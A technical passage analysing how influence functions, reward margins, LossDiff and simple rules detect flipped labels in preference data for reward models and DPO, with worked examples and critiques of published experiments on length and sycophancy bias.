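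The two factors also appear in a deep reward model, where the gradient of the margin takes the place of f. But m = θ · f no longer holds exactly, so the results below are only approximate for such a model. Li and colleagues (2026) give a more general version, with one error signal for the training example, one for the trusted example, and a similarity term linking them. They started with plain similarity between internal representations and tested the effect of including the error signals. On images with 20% wrong labels, similarity alone had an average precision of 0.218, and multiplying it by the training example's error signal, which includes its label, raised this to 0.337. On science questions, neither error signal helped much alone, but using both raised average precision for finding wrong answers from 0.100 to 0.984.

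### When the two rankings must agree

Suppose u points in the same direction as θ, so that u = cθ for some positive number c. The influence score becomes −c m σ(−m), which depends only on the margin. As a negative margin falls, both −m and σ(−m) grow, so the score rises. Influence therefore ranks the negative-margin pairs in the same order as the margin does and puts them all ahead of the positive-margin pairs. Both methods give a developer the same list if the developer flags no more pairs than there are negative margins.

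The two orders differ for margins above zero. The score reaches its lowest value at a margin of about 1.28 and then rises back towards zero, because the model makes almost no error on pairs with large margins. A pair with a margin of 5 therefore ranks as more suspicious than one with a margin of 1. The change in order adds no information about the labels, because two pairs with the same margin still get the same score. Influence can add evidence that the margin lacks only if u points in a different direction from θ.

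Random flips may not cause such a difference. Suppose the true reward is linear in the features, the feature differences follow a bell curve in every direction, and the training set is very large. Random flips then shrink all the weights by the same proportion. Correct labels in a trusted set are more consistent than the shrunken model predicts, so the trusted pairs push the weights back up in proportion, which makes u parallel to θ. Influence then has no advantage over the margin among negative-margin pairs, even with a perfect trusted set and an exact Hessian. Real networks can behave differently. In Wu's experiments, random label swaps made rewards follow length more closely, a distortion that a correctly labeled trusted set could reveal.

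Systematic flips can change the direction of θ. If many labels wrongly favor long responses, θ puts too much weight on length. The model then makes its largest errors on trusted pairs where the longer response is worse, which gives u a negative length component. If feature differences are spread evenly in all directions, the share of pairs for which m and u · f have opposite signs equals the angle between θ and u divided by 180°. That share is about 6% at 10° and about 36% at 65°.

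A held-out sample with the same bias as the training data is much less useful. At the minimum of the training loss, the average training gradient is zero, so the average gradient of a large sample from the same source should also be close to zero. The remainder comes mostly from sampling noise and how long training ran. If training stopped early, the weights are too small and u tends to point along θ, which reproduces the margin ranking. If the model has overfitted, the weights are too large and u can point the opposite way, making pairs with negative margins look helpful.

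### A worked example

Five pairs from a larger training set have two features, quality and length. Many labels in that set favor length, and the trained weights are θ = (1, 0.8). A trusted set without this bias gives u = (1, −0.5). The "opposition" column is −u · f, so a positive number means the pair opposes the trusted direction.

| Pair | f (quality, length) | Margin | Error | Opposition | Influence | Influence if u = θ |
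|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, flipped | (−2, 0) | −2.0 | 0.88 | 2.0 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| B, flipped | (−0.5, 2) | 1.1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| E, flipped | (−1, 6) | 3.8 | 0.02 | 4.0 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| C, clean | (0.3, −1) | −0.5 | 0.62 | −0.8 | −0.50 | 0.31 |
| D, clean | (1, 2) | 2.6 | 0.07 | 0.0 | 0.00 | −0.18 |

For example, pair B has a margin of −0.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.1 and a u · f of −0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −1.5, so its influence is 0.25 × 1.5, or about 0.37.

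The margin correctly identifies A, an obvious flip between responses of equal length. It fails to identify B and E because the model over-rewards the length of their chosen responses, and it wrongly marks C as suspect because its chosen response is better but shorter. Of the six comparisons between a flipped and a clean pair, the margin ranks three correctly, for an AUROC of 0.5. Influence ranks all six correctly, for an AUROC of 1.0.

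The last column keeps the influence formula but replaces u with θ. AUROC falls back to 0.5, although the three correct comparisons are not all the same as before. The formula had no advantage here without u, the direction that the trusted set supplied.

Pair E is the most biased of the flips, since its chosen response is worse and far longer. It also opposes the trusted direction most strongly, yet its influence score is only 0.09. The model already gives the wrong label a 98% probability, so a little more weight on the pair would hardly change the model. In general, the better a model has learned a bias from flipped pairs, the lower those pairs score. E still ranks above both clean pairs in this small example, but in a real dataset thousands of clean pairs could have scores near 0.09, and a developer working down from the top of the list might never reach E.

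An earlier checkpoint may reveal such a flip. At the start of training, the model has no preference, so its error on every pair is 0.5. With the same u, E would score 2.0, A 1.0 and B 0.75. This is another reason to sum scores over several checkpoints, as TracIn does.

### Getting the trusted data into a margin

The flips in this example can also be found without computing gradients for individual training pairs. If further training on the trusted set moves the weights by u, from (1, 0.8) to (2, 0.3), the ordinary margins become −4.0 for A, −0.4 for B, −0.2 for E, 0.3 for C and 2.6 for D. All three flips now have negative margins and both clean pairs have positive ones, so the margin also has an AUROC of 1.0. A fair test of influence would therefore include the margin from a model that has trained on the trusted set.

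Influence scores depend on which pairs the trusted set contains. Min and colleagues suggest sets aimed at a single fault, such as length bias, and a set labeled by experts. Scores computed against the expert set show which training labels agree with how the experts judge.

A trusted set can be too narrow, however. If its pairs differ only in length, u might be (0, −1). Pair A scores zero because its two responses are equally long, even though it is the one flip that the margin found easily. Pair D scores 0.14, ahead of E at 0.13, because its chosen response is long, even though that response is also better. AUROC is 0.67, above the margin's 0.5 but well below the broader trusted set's.

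### Self-influence and leverage

In self-influence, the training pair takes the place of the trusted pairs, and the formula becomes

self-influence = σ(−m)² (f · H⁻¹ f)

The first factor is the model's squared error. The second, called leverage, measures how unusual the pair's features are compared with the rest of the training data. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as capturing the "resistance" of the other training points. When many pairs share a feature, changing its weight would raise the loss on all of them, so one more pair has little effect on the weight. When almost no other pair has the feature, one pair can change the weight much more.

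*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) proposes self-influence as a way to choose examples for human inspection and tests the idea on images of handwritten digits. Correctly labeled outliers also score high because of their leverage. Suppose the curvature is 0.1 for quality and 0.0001 for a feature that appears in very few pairs. Flip A has a leverage of 40 and a self-influence of 31. A correctly labeled pair that differs by 1 on the rare feature, with a comfortable margin of 2, has a leverage of 10,000 and a self-influence of about 142, so it ranks as much more suspicious than the obvious flip.

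Damping can prevent this. With a damping constant of 0.01, the rare pair's self-influence drops to 1.4, while A's stays at 28. The same damping would hide a flipped pair whose only unusual feature was that rare feature.

Reversing a label changes the sign of f, and f appears twice in the leverage, so the signs cancel. With the model held fixed, a pair therefore has the same leverage whether its label is right or wrong. Within self-influence, the reversal changes only the error, which the margin already determines. For flips that occur regardless of content, leverage adds noise to a ranking by true margin. It could still help find systematic flips if they fall on unusual pairs.

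Leverage has a better use when the model has memorized a flip. For a training set of n pairs, removing one pair would change its margin to approximately

m − σ(−m) (f · H⁻¹ f) / n

The leverage correction estimates a pair's held-out margin without another training run. A flipped pair that the model has memorized may have a positive margin only because the model fitted a rare phrase in the chosen response. Such a pair has high leverage, so the correction can bring its estimated margin below zero. The formula assumes that removing the pair changes the model only slightly, so it is least accurate for the pairs with the highest leverage.

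### The same factors in DPO

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive the same split for DPO. (This is not the paper by Zhang, Jing and colleagues that introduced CRM.) They replace f with

d = β [ ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Their score is the model's error on the pair times the dot product of d with the error-weighted average of d over a validation set. They set the Hessian to the identity matrix, so by the definitions used so far this is gradient similarity. They also leave out the minus sign, so high scores mark helpful pairs and flips should have low ones.

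Using the identity matrix in place of the Hessian could change the rankings considerably. In the clothing-image experiment by Li and colleagues (2026), the rankings with and without the Hessian were almost uncorrelated overall, but they shared 38% of the examples in their top 5%, compared with 5% expected by chance.

Zhang and colleagues randomly sampled 5,000 training pairs and 3,000 validation pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B with DPO for five epochs and scored every training pair at each checkpoint. They then asked whether two signals that take less compute could replace the gradient calculation.

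The first is the implicit reward margin. Its correlation with their influence score reached 0.67 for Llama at an early checkpoint, which fits the algebra. When DPO begins, every implicit margin is zero and the error on every pair is 0.5, so the first updates move the model along the average d of the training pairs. The validation direction is also an average of d, over pairs from the same source. The two directions should therefore be similar, and so should early margins and influence scores.

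By the fifth epoch, the correlation for Llama had fallen to 0.06. Two effects described above could explain this. Influence approaches zero once a pair has a large margin, and the validation direction can diverge from the model's own direction as the model overfits.

### LossDiff

The second signal, LossDiff, brings in the validation data by training an auxiliary model on it:

LossDiff = (pair's loss under the current model) − (pair's loss under the auxiliary model)

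A negative LossDiff means the auxiliary model fits the pair worse than the current model does, which is a reason to suspect the pair's label. Zhang and colleagues prove that LossDiff is proportional to their influence score if the auxiliary model is one small gradient step away from the current one. In practice they train the auxiliary model for a full stage, so they call the proof a local approximation. For Qwen, the correlation between LossDiff and influence was 0.77, and it declined less over training than the correlation between margin and influence.

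The longer training may be an advantage for finding flips. In the worked example, moving the weights by u raises the loss by 1.89 for A, 0.78 for E and 0.63 for B, leaves it unchanged for D, and lowers it by 0.42 for C. E now ranks second because the model's error on it grows as its margin drops from 3.8 to −0.2. Influence measures only the start of that move, when the error on E is still tiny.

Zhang and colleagues combine the two signals by keeping pairs that fall in the middle range of both. They measure agreement with influence using the overlap coefficient, which is the number of pairs two selections share divided by the size of the smaller selection.

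| Selection compared with influence | Qwen, epoch 1 | Qwen, epoch 5 | Llama, epoch 1 | Llama, epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit margin | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| LossDiff | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Large selections overlap by chance, so these overlaps are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. Two random selections that each keep 60% of the pairs would have an overlap of about 0.60. The overlaps also measure agreement about which pairs to keep, whereas finding flips depends on agreement about which pairs are most harmful.

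### A misleading difference in running time

On one H100 graphics processor, scoring the 5,000 pairs with Qwen took 3 hours 17 minutes using influence and 2 minutes 4 seconds using LossDiff and the margin. With Llama, influence took almost 10 hours, while LossDiff and the margin took 5 minutes. The shorter times cover one forward pass through each of the two models, but not training the auxiliary model. Training it for one epoch on 3,000 validation pairs should add about two minutes for Qwen, using the earlier estimate that each training pair takes as much computation as three forward passes.

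Influence took about 1.4 seconds per training pair, over 100 times as long as a forward pass. (The paper's table labels this figure as pairs per second, but the running times show that it is seconds per pair.) By the same estimate, influence for this experiment needs about as much arithmetic as 24,000 forward passes, and LossDiff needs about as much as 19,000, including the auxiliary training. Most of the reported gap in running time must therefore come from how the software computed and handled separate gradients. Min and colleagues took only 0.4 seconds per pair with an 8-billion-parameter model, though they computed gradients only for a small add-on.

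### Why the middle trained best

To find out which pairs were useful, Zhang and colleagues split the training data into thirds by influence and continued training from each checkpoint on one third at a time. They tested the resulting models on 300 other pairs.

- With the least helpful third, the test loss rose and the average test margin fell below zero.
- With the middle third, the loss fell steadily and the margin rose.
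- With the most helpful third, the loss first fell and then rose, even though the average margin kept increasing.

In the last case, a few pairs gained very large margins while the margins of many others fell. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the middle third is the most valuable, and they propose a truncated influence function that drops both extremes. Repeating the test with overlapping groups of 60% gave the same pattern.

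The result for the least helpful third is close to guaranteed. These pairs have gradients that oppose the validation gradient, and the test pairs come from the same source as the validation pairs, so training on the least helpful third should hurt test performance whether or not its labels are wrong. The paper describes the least helpful pairs as likely to be noisy or ambiguous, but the experiment does not check their labels.

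The success of the middle third is more surprising, and the error factor partly explains it. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has an influence near zero, so many clean, well-learned pairs land in the middle. Zhang and colleagues also point to mistakes in the validation labels, which they show make the highest and lowest scores less reliable. Their derivation does not show that the middle is more reliable, since small errors can easily move a pair into or out of the middle too.

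They then applied the signals that take less compute to larger models, using 48,908 training pairs and 12,227 validation pairs from UltraFeedback. The table shows how often a language model judge preferred a model's answers after DPO to its answers before, with ties counting as half.

| Model | All pairs | Middle margins | Middle LossDiff | Middle of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 76.9% | 82.4% | 84.0% |
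| Qwen3-8B | 61.4% | 61.7% | 64.7% | 67.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 70.5% | 75.4% | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 65.9% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 78.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 75.3% | 82.6% | 80.6% | 86.1% |

For the two 8-billion-parameter models, the margin alone barely changed the result, and most of the gain came from LossDiff. For the smaller models, the margin did about as well as LossDiff without using any validation data. On the smallest model, selecting pairs by truncated influence gave 85.4%, slightly below the combination of LossDiff and the margin, which takes less compute.

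Using the validation pairs as extra training data did not produce these gains. For Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the win rate from 77.6% to 75.2%. The combined selection still reached 79.0% when Zhang and colleagues reversed 40% of the validation labels at random. Random reversals weaken the average validation signal but need not change its direction, which may explain why the method still worked.

These experiments show which pairs were useful for training. None of them planted flips in the training data, so they don't show how many wrong labels a score would find. A pair's usefulness can depend on what a model has already learned, even though a flipped label is flipped regardless of the model. Zhang and colleagues found that the selected pairs differed between models, with more overlap within the Pythia family than across families.

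## Head-to-head tests on planted flips

Min and colleagues tested influence scores and a margin filter on the length and sycophancy flips they planted in Anthropic-HH. For each test, they trained a Llama-3-8B reward model for four epochs on 15,000 pairs. They flipped 984 labels (6.56%) in the length test and about 626 (4.17%) in the sycophancy test.

The trusted sets came from the dataset's validation split. The length set, which the researchers call the Concise set, held 2,629 pairs in which the chosen response was shorter. The sycophancy set held 171 pairs in which the chosen response was less sycophantic. The researchers computed the influence scores using DataInf with compressed gradients.

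Five detectors gave every training pair a suspicion score. The table shows AUROC, average precision (AP), and the share of clean pairs that each detector does not flag when it catches 80% of the flips.

| Detector | Length AUROC | Length AP | Clean pairs left alone | Sycophancy AUROC | Sycophancy AP | Clean pairs left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.237 | 66.4% | 0.711 | 0.121 | 48.9% |
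| Confidence | 0.616 | 0.094 | 36.1% | 0.585 | 0.064 | 29.7% |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.079 | 33.3% | 0.533 | 0.045 | 27.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.082 | 27.7% | 0.560 | 0.052 | 23.7% |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.582 | 0.083 | 30.3% | 0.533 | 0.047 | 23.0% |

Influence scores lead on every measure. With 984 flips, the sampling error in an AUROC of 0.8 is about 0.01, so sampling error does not explain the lead for these two trained models. The table gives one value per detector, so it does not show how much the results vary across training runs.

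The "confidence" score is σ(m) with the sign reversed, where m is the reward margin, so it ranks the pairs exactly as the margin does. The margins are in-sample, because they come from a model that had already trained on each pair four times. The paper describes no detector that uses a held-out margin, an ensemble or a loss trajectory.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction is, and it peaks at a margin of zero. It doesn't depend on the label, because swapping the two responses only swaps σ(m) and 1 − σ(m). If every margin in the training set were positive, entropy and confidence would rank the pairs identically. Their similar scores on length flips suggest that the model had fitted most of its training labels, including many of the flips, by the end of training.

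The last two detectors measure how far the network's activations on a training pair are from its activations on the trusted pairs. Min and colleagues tried all 32 layers and kept the one with the highest AUROC on the planted flips. This gave the detectors an unfair advantage, but they still barely beat guessing. Both used the same trusted pairs as the influence score, so a trusted set doesn't help every method that uses it.

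### False alarms

At 80% recall, each detector catches about 787 of the 984 length flips. Influence also flags 33.6% of the 14,016 clean pairs, and confidence flags 63.9%.

| Test and detector | Flips caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, influence | 787 of 984 | 4,700 | 14% |
| Length, confidence | 787 of 984 | 9,000 | 8% |
| Sycophancy, influence | 500 of 626 | 7,300 | 6% |
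| Sycophancy, confidence | 500 of 626 | 10,100 | 5% |

Random selection would have a precision of 6.6% in the length test and 4.2% in the sycophancy test. Using influence scores therefore saves a reviewer from reading more than 4,000 pairs in the length test, but they still have to read about 5,500, over a third of the dataset, to find 787 flips. In the sycophancy test, they would have to read more than half the dataset.

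### What a perfect judge would score

Labels that were already wrong account for part of this. Reviewers working with Min and colleagues judged 13 of 100 random pairs in the length data to be mislabeled and 18 to be tied. In the sycophancy data, they judged 33 to be mislabeled and 8 to be tied. At that rate, the sycophancy training set already held nearly 5,000 wrong labels, about eight times the number of planted flips.

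Suppose a judge always knows which response is better, and ranks wrong labels as most suspicious, ties next and correct labels last. This judge will miss the planted flips that happened to correct a wrong label. If a share r of the original labels is correct, w is wrong and t is tied, and if the reversed pairs were typical, this judge's AUROC is

0.5 + (r − w)(1 + t) / 2

This gives 0.5 + 0.56 × 1.18 / 2 = 0.83 for the length test and 0.5 + 0.26 × 1.08 / 2 = 0.64 for the sycophancy test.

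Influence scored 0.71 on sycophancy, above the perfect judge's 0.64. If that lead is real, influence must be responding to something other than which response is worse, most likely sycophancy itself. With only 100 pairs, the judge's score could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.53 to 0.74, so influence may not have beaten it. Even so, the tests clearly reward finding the planted attribute as well as finding mistakes. Confidence contains no information about which attribute the experimenters planted, and its score of 0.585 looks less poor compared with the judge's 0.64 than with 1.

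The same limit applies to the two language models that Min and colleagues used as judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each read three worked examples and then picked the more helpful and honest response in every pair, so a pair counted as flagged when the judge picked the rejected response. A judge of this kind has a single true positive rate and a single false positive rate instead of a curve. With the threshold set to match a judge's false positive rate, influence caught more of the planted flips:

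- 5.3 percentage points more than GPT-4o for length, and 14.8 for sycophancy
- 25.6 percentage points more than Gemini for length, and 11.9 for sycophancy

Giving Gemini up to 50 examples did not help. The prompt template puts the chosen response first, so a judge that tends to favor the first answer would miss flips for that reason alone. Both judges are 2024 models, and a stronger one might close the five-point gap on length.

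### Changing the trusted set

To see how much the trusted set mattered, Min and colleagues kept the length flips in place and computed influence against other sets.

| Trusted set | Pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Concise: same dataset, chosen response shorter | 2,629 | 0.800 |
| Verbose: same dataset, chosen response longer | 3,492 | 0.202 |
| HelpSteer2: other dataset, chosen response shorter | 145 | 0.620 |

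The Verbose set contains ordinary human labels from the same source as the Concise set. With the Verbose set, however, influence scores rank a clean pair as more suspicious than a flipped one about four times out of five. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.798, almost identical to the Concise result.

This symmetry may follow from how influence scores are calculated. Together the two sets make up the whole validation split of 6,121 pairs. The gradient of the loss on the whole split should be close to zero, because the split is a large sample from the same source as the training data. If it is, the gradients of the two parts must point in opposite directions. Whatever the parts have in common, such as the preference for better answers, cancels out, leaving their difference in length. On this reading, the Concise set mainly made the detector more likely to flag pairs with long chosen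 responses. Min and colleagues similarly conclude that influence here may track verbosity more than quality. They add that the full validation split still detects some of the flips, though less well than the Concise set.

HelpSteer2 is a public dataset in which people graded responses on several qualities. The researchers took pairs where the more helpful response was also the shorter one. The preferences in this set ran in the right direction, but AUROC fell to 0.620, about the same as the 0.616 that confidence reached without a trusted set. The set's small size doesn't explain the drop, because random samples of 50 pairs from the Concise set worked about as well as samples of thousands. The prompts in HelpSteer2 are more varied, and a newer model wrote the responses. Trusted pairs apparently have to resemble the training pairs for their gradients to align.

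Fifty pairs are enough for length and 100 for sycophancy, which is the paper's most encouraging result for someone with a limited budget. It also makes the comparison with confidence harder to interpret, because the margin filter could have used those pairs too. LossDiff, which compares a pair's loss before and after training on trusted data, would have been a fairer baseline.

### A rule that needs no model

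Someone who suspects length bias can also just check whether the chosen response is longer. Every planted length flip meets this condition by construction, so the rule has 100% recall. Its false positive rate is the share of clean pairs in which the chosen response is also longer.

In 2,016 of the 3,000 pairs that Min and colleagues selected for length bias, the longer response had already won. In the 12,000 pairs they left alone, the share is unknown, but there are two ways to estimate it:

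- If it matches the selected pairs, it is 2,016 / 3,000 = 67%. The rule then flags 2,016 + 8,064 = 10,080 clean pairs, or 72% of them.
- If it matches the validation split, it is 3,492 / 6,121 = 57%. The rule then flags 2,016 + 6,846 = 8,862 clean pairs, or 63%.

A yes-or-no rule ranks each flip above every clean pair it passes and ties it with every clean pair it flags. If ties count as half, the rule's AUROC is 1 − 0.72 / 2 = 0.64 under the first estimate and 1 − 0.63 / 2 = 0.68 under the second. On this test, a word count therefore has a higher AUROC than both the 8-billion-parameter model's margins and influence computed with HelpSteer2.

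Influence with the Concise set is still well ahead with an AUROC of 0.80, so it must do more than detect which response is longer. Even if it ranked every flip above every clean pair with a shorter chosen response, it would need an AUROC of at least 0.68 to 0.72 among pairs where the longer response was chosen to reach 0.80 overall. The extra information could come from the size of the length difference, the quality of the responses, or the model's error on each pair, which is one of the two factors in an influence score.

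The margin also determines that error. A developer could list all pairs with a longer chosen response first and sort them by margin, without computing any gradients. If the margin separates flips from clean pairs as well within that group as it does overall, this two-step rule would have an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.76. That would close roughly 60% to 75% of the gap between confidence and influence. If the model has learned to reward length, the margin should do better within the group than overall, and the gap would shrink further. Min and colleagues did not test this rule, so these figures are only estimates.

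The sycophancy flips have an equivalent rule. The researchers used sycophancy grades from two language models to choose which labels to reverse, so those grades are nearly enough to find the flips. In the validation split, the chosen response was the more sycophantic one in 150 of 1,071 pairs. If the training pairs are similar and most of the rest are ties, flagging every pair whose chosen response has the higher grade would catch all the planted flips and about 15% of the clean pairs, for an AUROC of about 0.93.

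But this rule requires grading all 30,000 training responses with both models, whereas influence required grades for only the 2,142 validation responses. Influence scores can extend a small number of careful judgments to a large dataset, which a word count can't do. This is most useful for faults that take a lot of work to measure, and length is about the easiest fault to measure.

### A reward model that ranks new pairs at chance

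A reward margin can only be as informative as the reward model that produces it. Min and colleagues report their length-test models' accuracy separately on the Concise and Verbose sets. From these figures, we can calculate each model's overall accuracy, weighted by set size, and how often it prefers the shorter response.

| Training labels | Concise accuracy | Verbose accuracy | Overall accuracy | Prefers shorter |
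|---|---|---|---|---|
| With planted length flips | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% | 52.9% |
| Plus 492 labels reversed by influence | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% | 56.0% |
| Plus 984 reversed | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% | 59.3% |
| Plus 1,476 reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% | 62.9% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% | 58.3% |

In the first row, the model behind the length test ranked 47.1% of new pairs correctly ((2,629 × 49.93% + 3,492 × 44.93%) / 6,121), slightly worse than chance. Training on the original labels raised this accuracy to only 49.0%. The model trained on those labels preferred the shorter response 58.5% of the time when people preferred it too, and 58.2% of the time when they didn't, so its choice contained almost no information about which response was better.

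These accuracies are surprisingly low. In the GAPO experiments, ordinary DPO ranked 62.9% of Anthropic-HH test pairs correctly even with 20% of the training labels flipped. It is also strange that a model trained on extra labels favoring long responses still prefers the shorter response more than half the time. Either these reward models learned almost nothing that generalizes to new pairs, or something is wrong with the reported accuracies.

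If the accuracies are right, the length test is weak evidence of how influence compares with the margins of a competent reward model. Cross-fitting would not have helped the margin, since a held-out margin from a model at chance is mostly noise. The 0.616 may only reflect that some flips were harder to memorize than clean pairs. PLC-DPO's margins reached 0.731, though on random flips in a different dataset. The model's weakness also makes influence look more impressive, because influence found flips using a model that could not rank responses, with the trusted labels supplying the direction the model lacked.

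The sycophancy test is fairer to the margin in this respect. Its model ranked 206 of the 321 graded validation pairs correctly, or 64%. Influence also led confidence by less, 0.126 compared with 0.184 in the length test.

### What relabeling changed

The middle rows of the table test whether correcting the flagged labels helped. Min and colleagues reversed the labels with the highest influence scores, using a number equal to 50%, 100% or 150% of the planted flips, and retrained the reward model each time. At 150%, accuracy on the Concise set rose by 14.2 points, to a higher level than with the original labels. The researchers suggest that relabeling also removed some biased labels already in Anthropic-HH.

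However, accuracy on the Verbose set fell by 6.9 points. Because that set is larger, overall accuracy rose by only 2.2 points and remained below 50%. The preference for short responses changed much more, rising from 52.9% to 62.9%, above the 58.3% of the model trained on the original labels. This is at least as consistent with overcorrection as with the removal of old mistakes. The Concise set also served both to choose which labels to reverse and to measure the improvement, so some of the 14 points would appear even if many of the reversals were wrong.

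The same sum for sycophancy looks better.

| Training labels | Less sycophantic preferred (171 pairs) | More sycophantic preferred (150 pairs) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted sycophancy flips | 55.6% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Plus labels reversed, 50% of flip count | 62.0% | 73.3% | 67.3% |
| Plus 100% | 62.0% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Plus 150% | 71.9% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| Original labels | 62.6% | 74.0% | 67.9% |

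Overall accuracy rose by 5.9 points (19 more correct pairs out of 321). Each overall figure has a sampling error of about 2.6 points, and the dip in the third row shows how much the numbers fluctuate. The table leaves out the other 750 validation pairs, so it can't show whether relabeling helped or hurt on pairs that didn't involve sycophancy.

### People check the unaltered labels

Planted flips stand in for real errors, so Min and colleagues also trained on the original labels and had people read the 100 pairs with the highest influence scores. Four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, picked the more helpful and honest response without knowing the recorded label. They could also call a tie.

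| Pairs reviewed | Mislabeled | Correct | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, top 100 by influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, top 100 by influence | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, 100 at random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is better evidence than the planted flips, because the annotators judged the responses themselves. Influence picked out wrong labels 3.6 times as often as chance in the length data and 1.7 times as often in the sycophancy data. In many of the flagged length pairs, a long, partly false response was marked as better than a short, accurate one. In one pair, the question is what to do when locked out of a car, and the chosen response describes how to get a jump-start from an app.

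In the length data, automatically reversing even the top 100 labels on the influence list would correct 47 labels and make 38 correct ones wrong. The annotators did not read the 100 pairs with the lowest reward margins, so the check compares influence scores with chance but not with reward margins, which take less compute.

In the ten-model study of Anthropic-HH by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 disagreed with 84% of the labels on the 500 held-out pairs with the lowest average margins. The corresponding figure for influence was 47%, among the top 100 of 15,000, which is a smaller share of the data. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because GPT-4 checked the labels in the margin study, while people, who could declare ties, checked them in the influence study. Still, the comparison suggests that margins from well-trained models can find real errors at least as reliably as influence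 did in this check.

### A labeler who is consistently wrong

Min and colleagues ran another experiment in which the flips follow from a labeler's priorities. HelpSteer2 includes human grades for the correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity of each response. A simulated labeler multiplies each grade by a weight, adds up the results and prefers the response with the higher total. Alice, the expert, uses the weights 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so she slightly dislikes verbosity. One version of Bob, the non-expert, uses 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3.

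If one of two otherwise identical responses is one point less correct and one point more verbose, Bob scores it 1.9 higher than the other (−1.1 + 3), while Alice scores it 1.37 lower (−1.04 − 0.33). Bob's labels agree with Alice's on 73% of 8,218 training pairs, averaged over five versions of Bob. Alice labels only 432 pairs, which serve as the trusted set.

This is the most extreme kind of systematic flip. Bob never contradicts himself, so a reward model that learned his priorities perfectly would give all his labels positive margins. A low positive margin would still be a hint, since Alice is most likely to disagree with Bob on his close calls. But his confident mistakes would look like correct labels, and only outside information can reveal them.

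The procedure for correcting Bob has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on Bob's labels.
2. Compute each label's influence on the loss over Alice's pairs.
3. Treat the half with the highest scores as likely mistakes and the other half as sound.
4. Fit a support vector machine, which looks for the weights that best separate the two halves, and give those weights to Bob.

Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points, and the cosine similarity between their weights rose by 0.45. Using distances between activations in step 2 made both measures worse. About 50 of Alice's labels were enough for influence scores to work reasonably well.

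The reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, even though the labels were much better. The setup also favors the method, as the researchers acknowledge, because Alice and Bob see identical grades and differ only in how they weigh them. The researchers left confidence and entropy out of this experiment because, they argued, those can only detect errors in the training labels. That reason does not rule out a margin from a model trained further on Alice's pairs, which could have filled the same role in step 2.

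### Wrong labels in ordinary classification

Researchers have used influence to look for wrong labels in ordinary classifiers since 2017, and one of the earliest tests is the closest to a direct comparison with the margin. Koh and Liang flipped a random 10% of the labels on 4,147 emails, then trained a logistic regression to recognize spam from word counts. They simulated a person checking the emails in order of self-influence, in order of training loss, or at random. With two classes, the emails with the highest loss have the lowest margin. Ordering by self-influence found more of the flips for the same number of emails checked, and this held across 40 repetitions with different flips. They show the size of the advantage only as a gap between curves.

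No method in that test had trusted data, so the advantage came from the gradients and the Hessian. The likely reason is leverage, which exposes flipped emails that the model has memorized through their rare words. Koh and Liang say self-influence approximates the error on an email had it been left out of training, which is close to a held-out loss. Their experiment therefore shows an estimated held-out signal beating an in-sample one. They did not test the actual held-out loss, which cross-fitting would have provided with little compute for a model this small.

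Trusted data can improve on this. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) used the same emails and set aside 500 with correct labels. Its method looks for the training emails most responsible for wrong predictions on those 500, and it found flips faster than self-influence did. All the methods trained on the 500 trusted emails, so the gain came from using them to direct the search, not just from having more clean training data.

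TracIn's best-known result comes from an image dataset, CIFAR-10. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) changed 10% of the labels to the incorrect class that a well-trained model scored highest. Sorting the examples by self-influence, summed over checkpoints, put more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of the list. Standard influence functions and a third attribution method put less than 50% there. The comparison did not include training loss.

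It would have been an informative one, because TracIn's score in this experiment is close to a loss trajectory. Garima and colleagues used only the gradients of the network's last layer. For that layer, the squared length of an image's gradient is

(squared size of the prediction error) × (squared length of the feature vector)

where the feature vector is the input to the last layer. If the feature vectors have similar lengths, summing over checkpoints ranks images by their errors over the course of training, and a log of predictions would give nearly the same order for free. The network ended up fitting 99.6% of its training labels, wrong ones included, so it makes sense that a score drawing on earlier checkpoints beat methods that looked only at the final model. Garima and colleagues also found that different checkpoints exposed different mistakes, with more mislabeled deer and frogs early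 on and more trucks later.

Other tests use weaker baselines. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports that using self-influence to choose which 20% of the images to check can find over 80% of the wrong labels in a set of handwritten digits, but it compares this only with choosing images at random.

Li and colleagues' 2026 noisy-label experiment is more thorough. They trained a network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of them with random wrong labels, and computed influence against 5,000 trusted images. The table shows the best settings for each method. "Class score" is the network's output for the correct class of a trusted image, and "lead" is that score minus the highest score of any other class.

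| Method and trusted quantity | AUROC | Average precision | Precision in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, loss | 0.653 | 0.401 | 51% |
| TracIn, class score | 0.716 | 0.602 | 83% |
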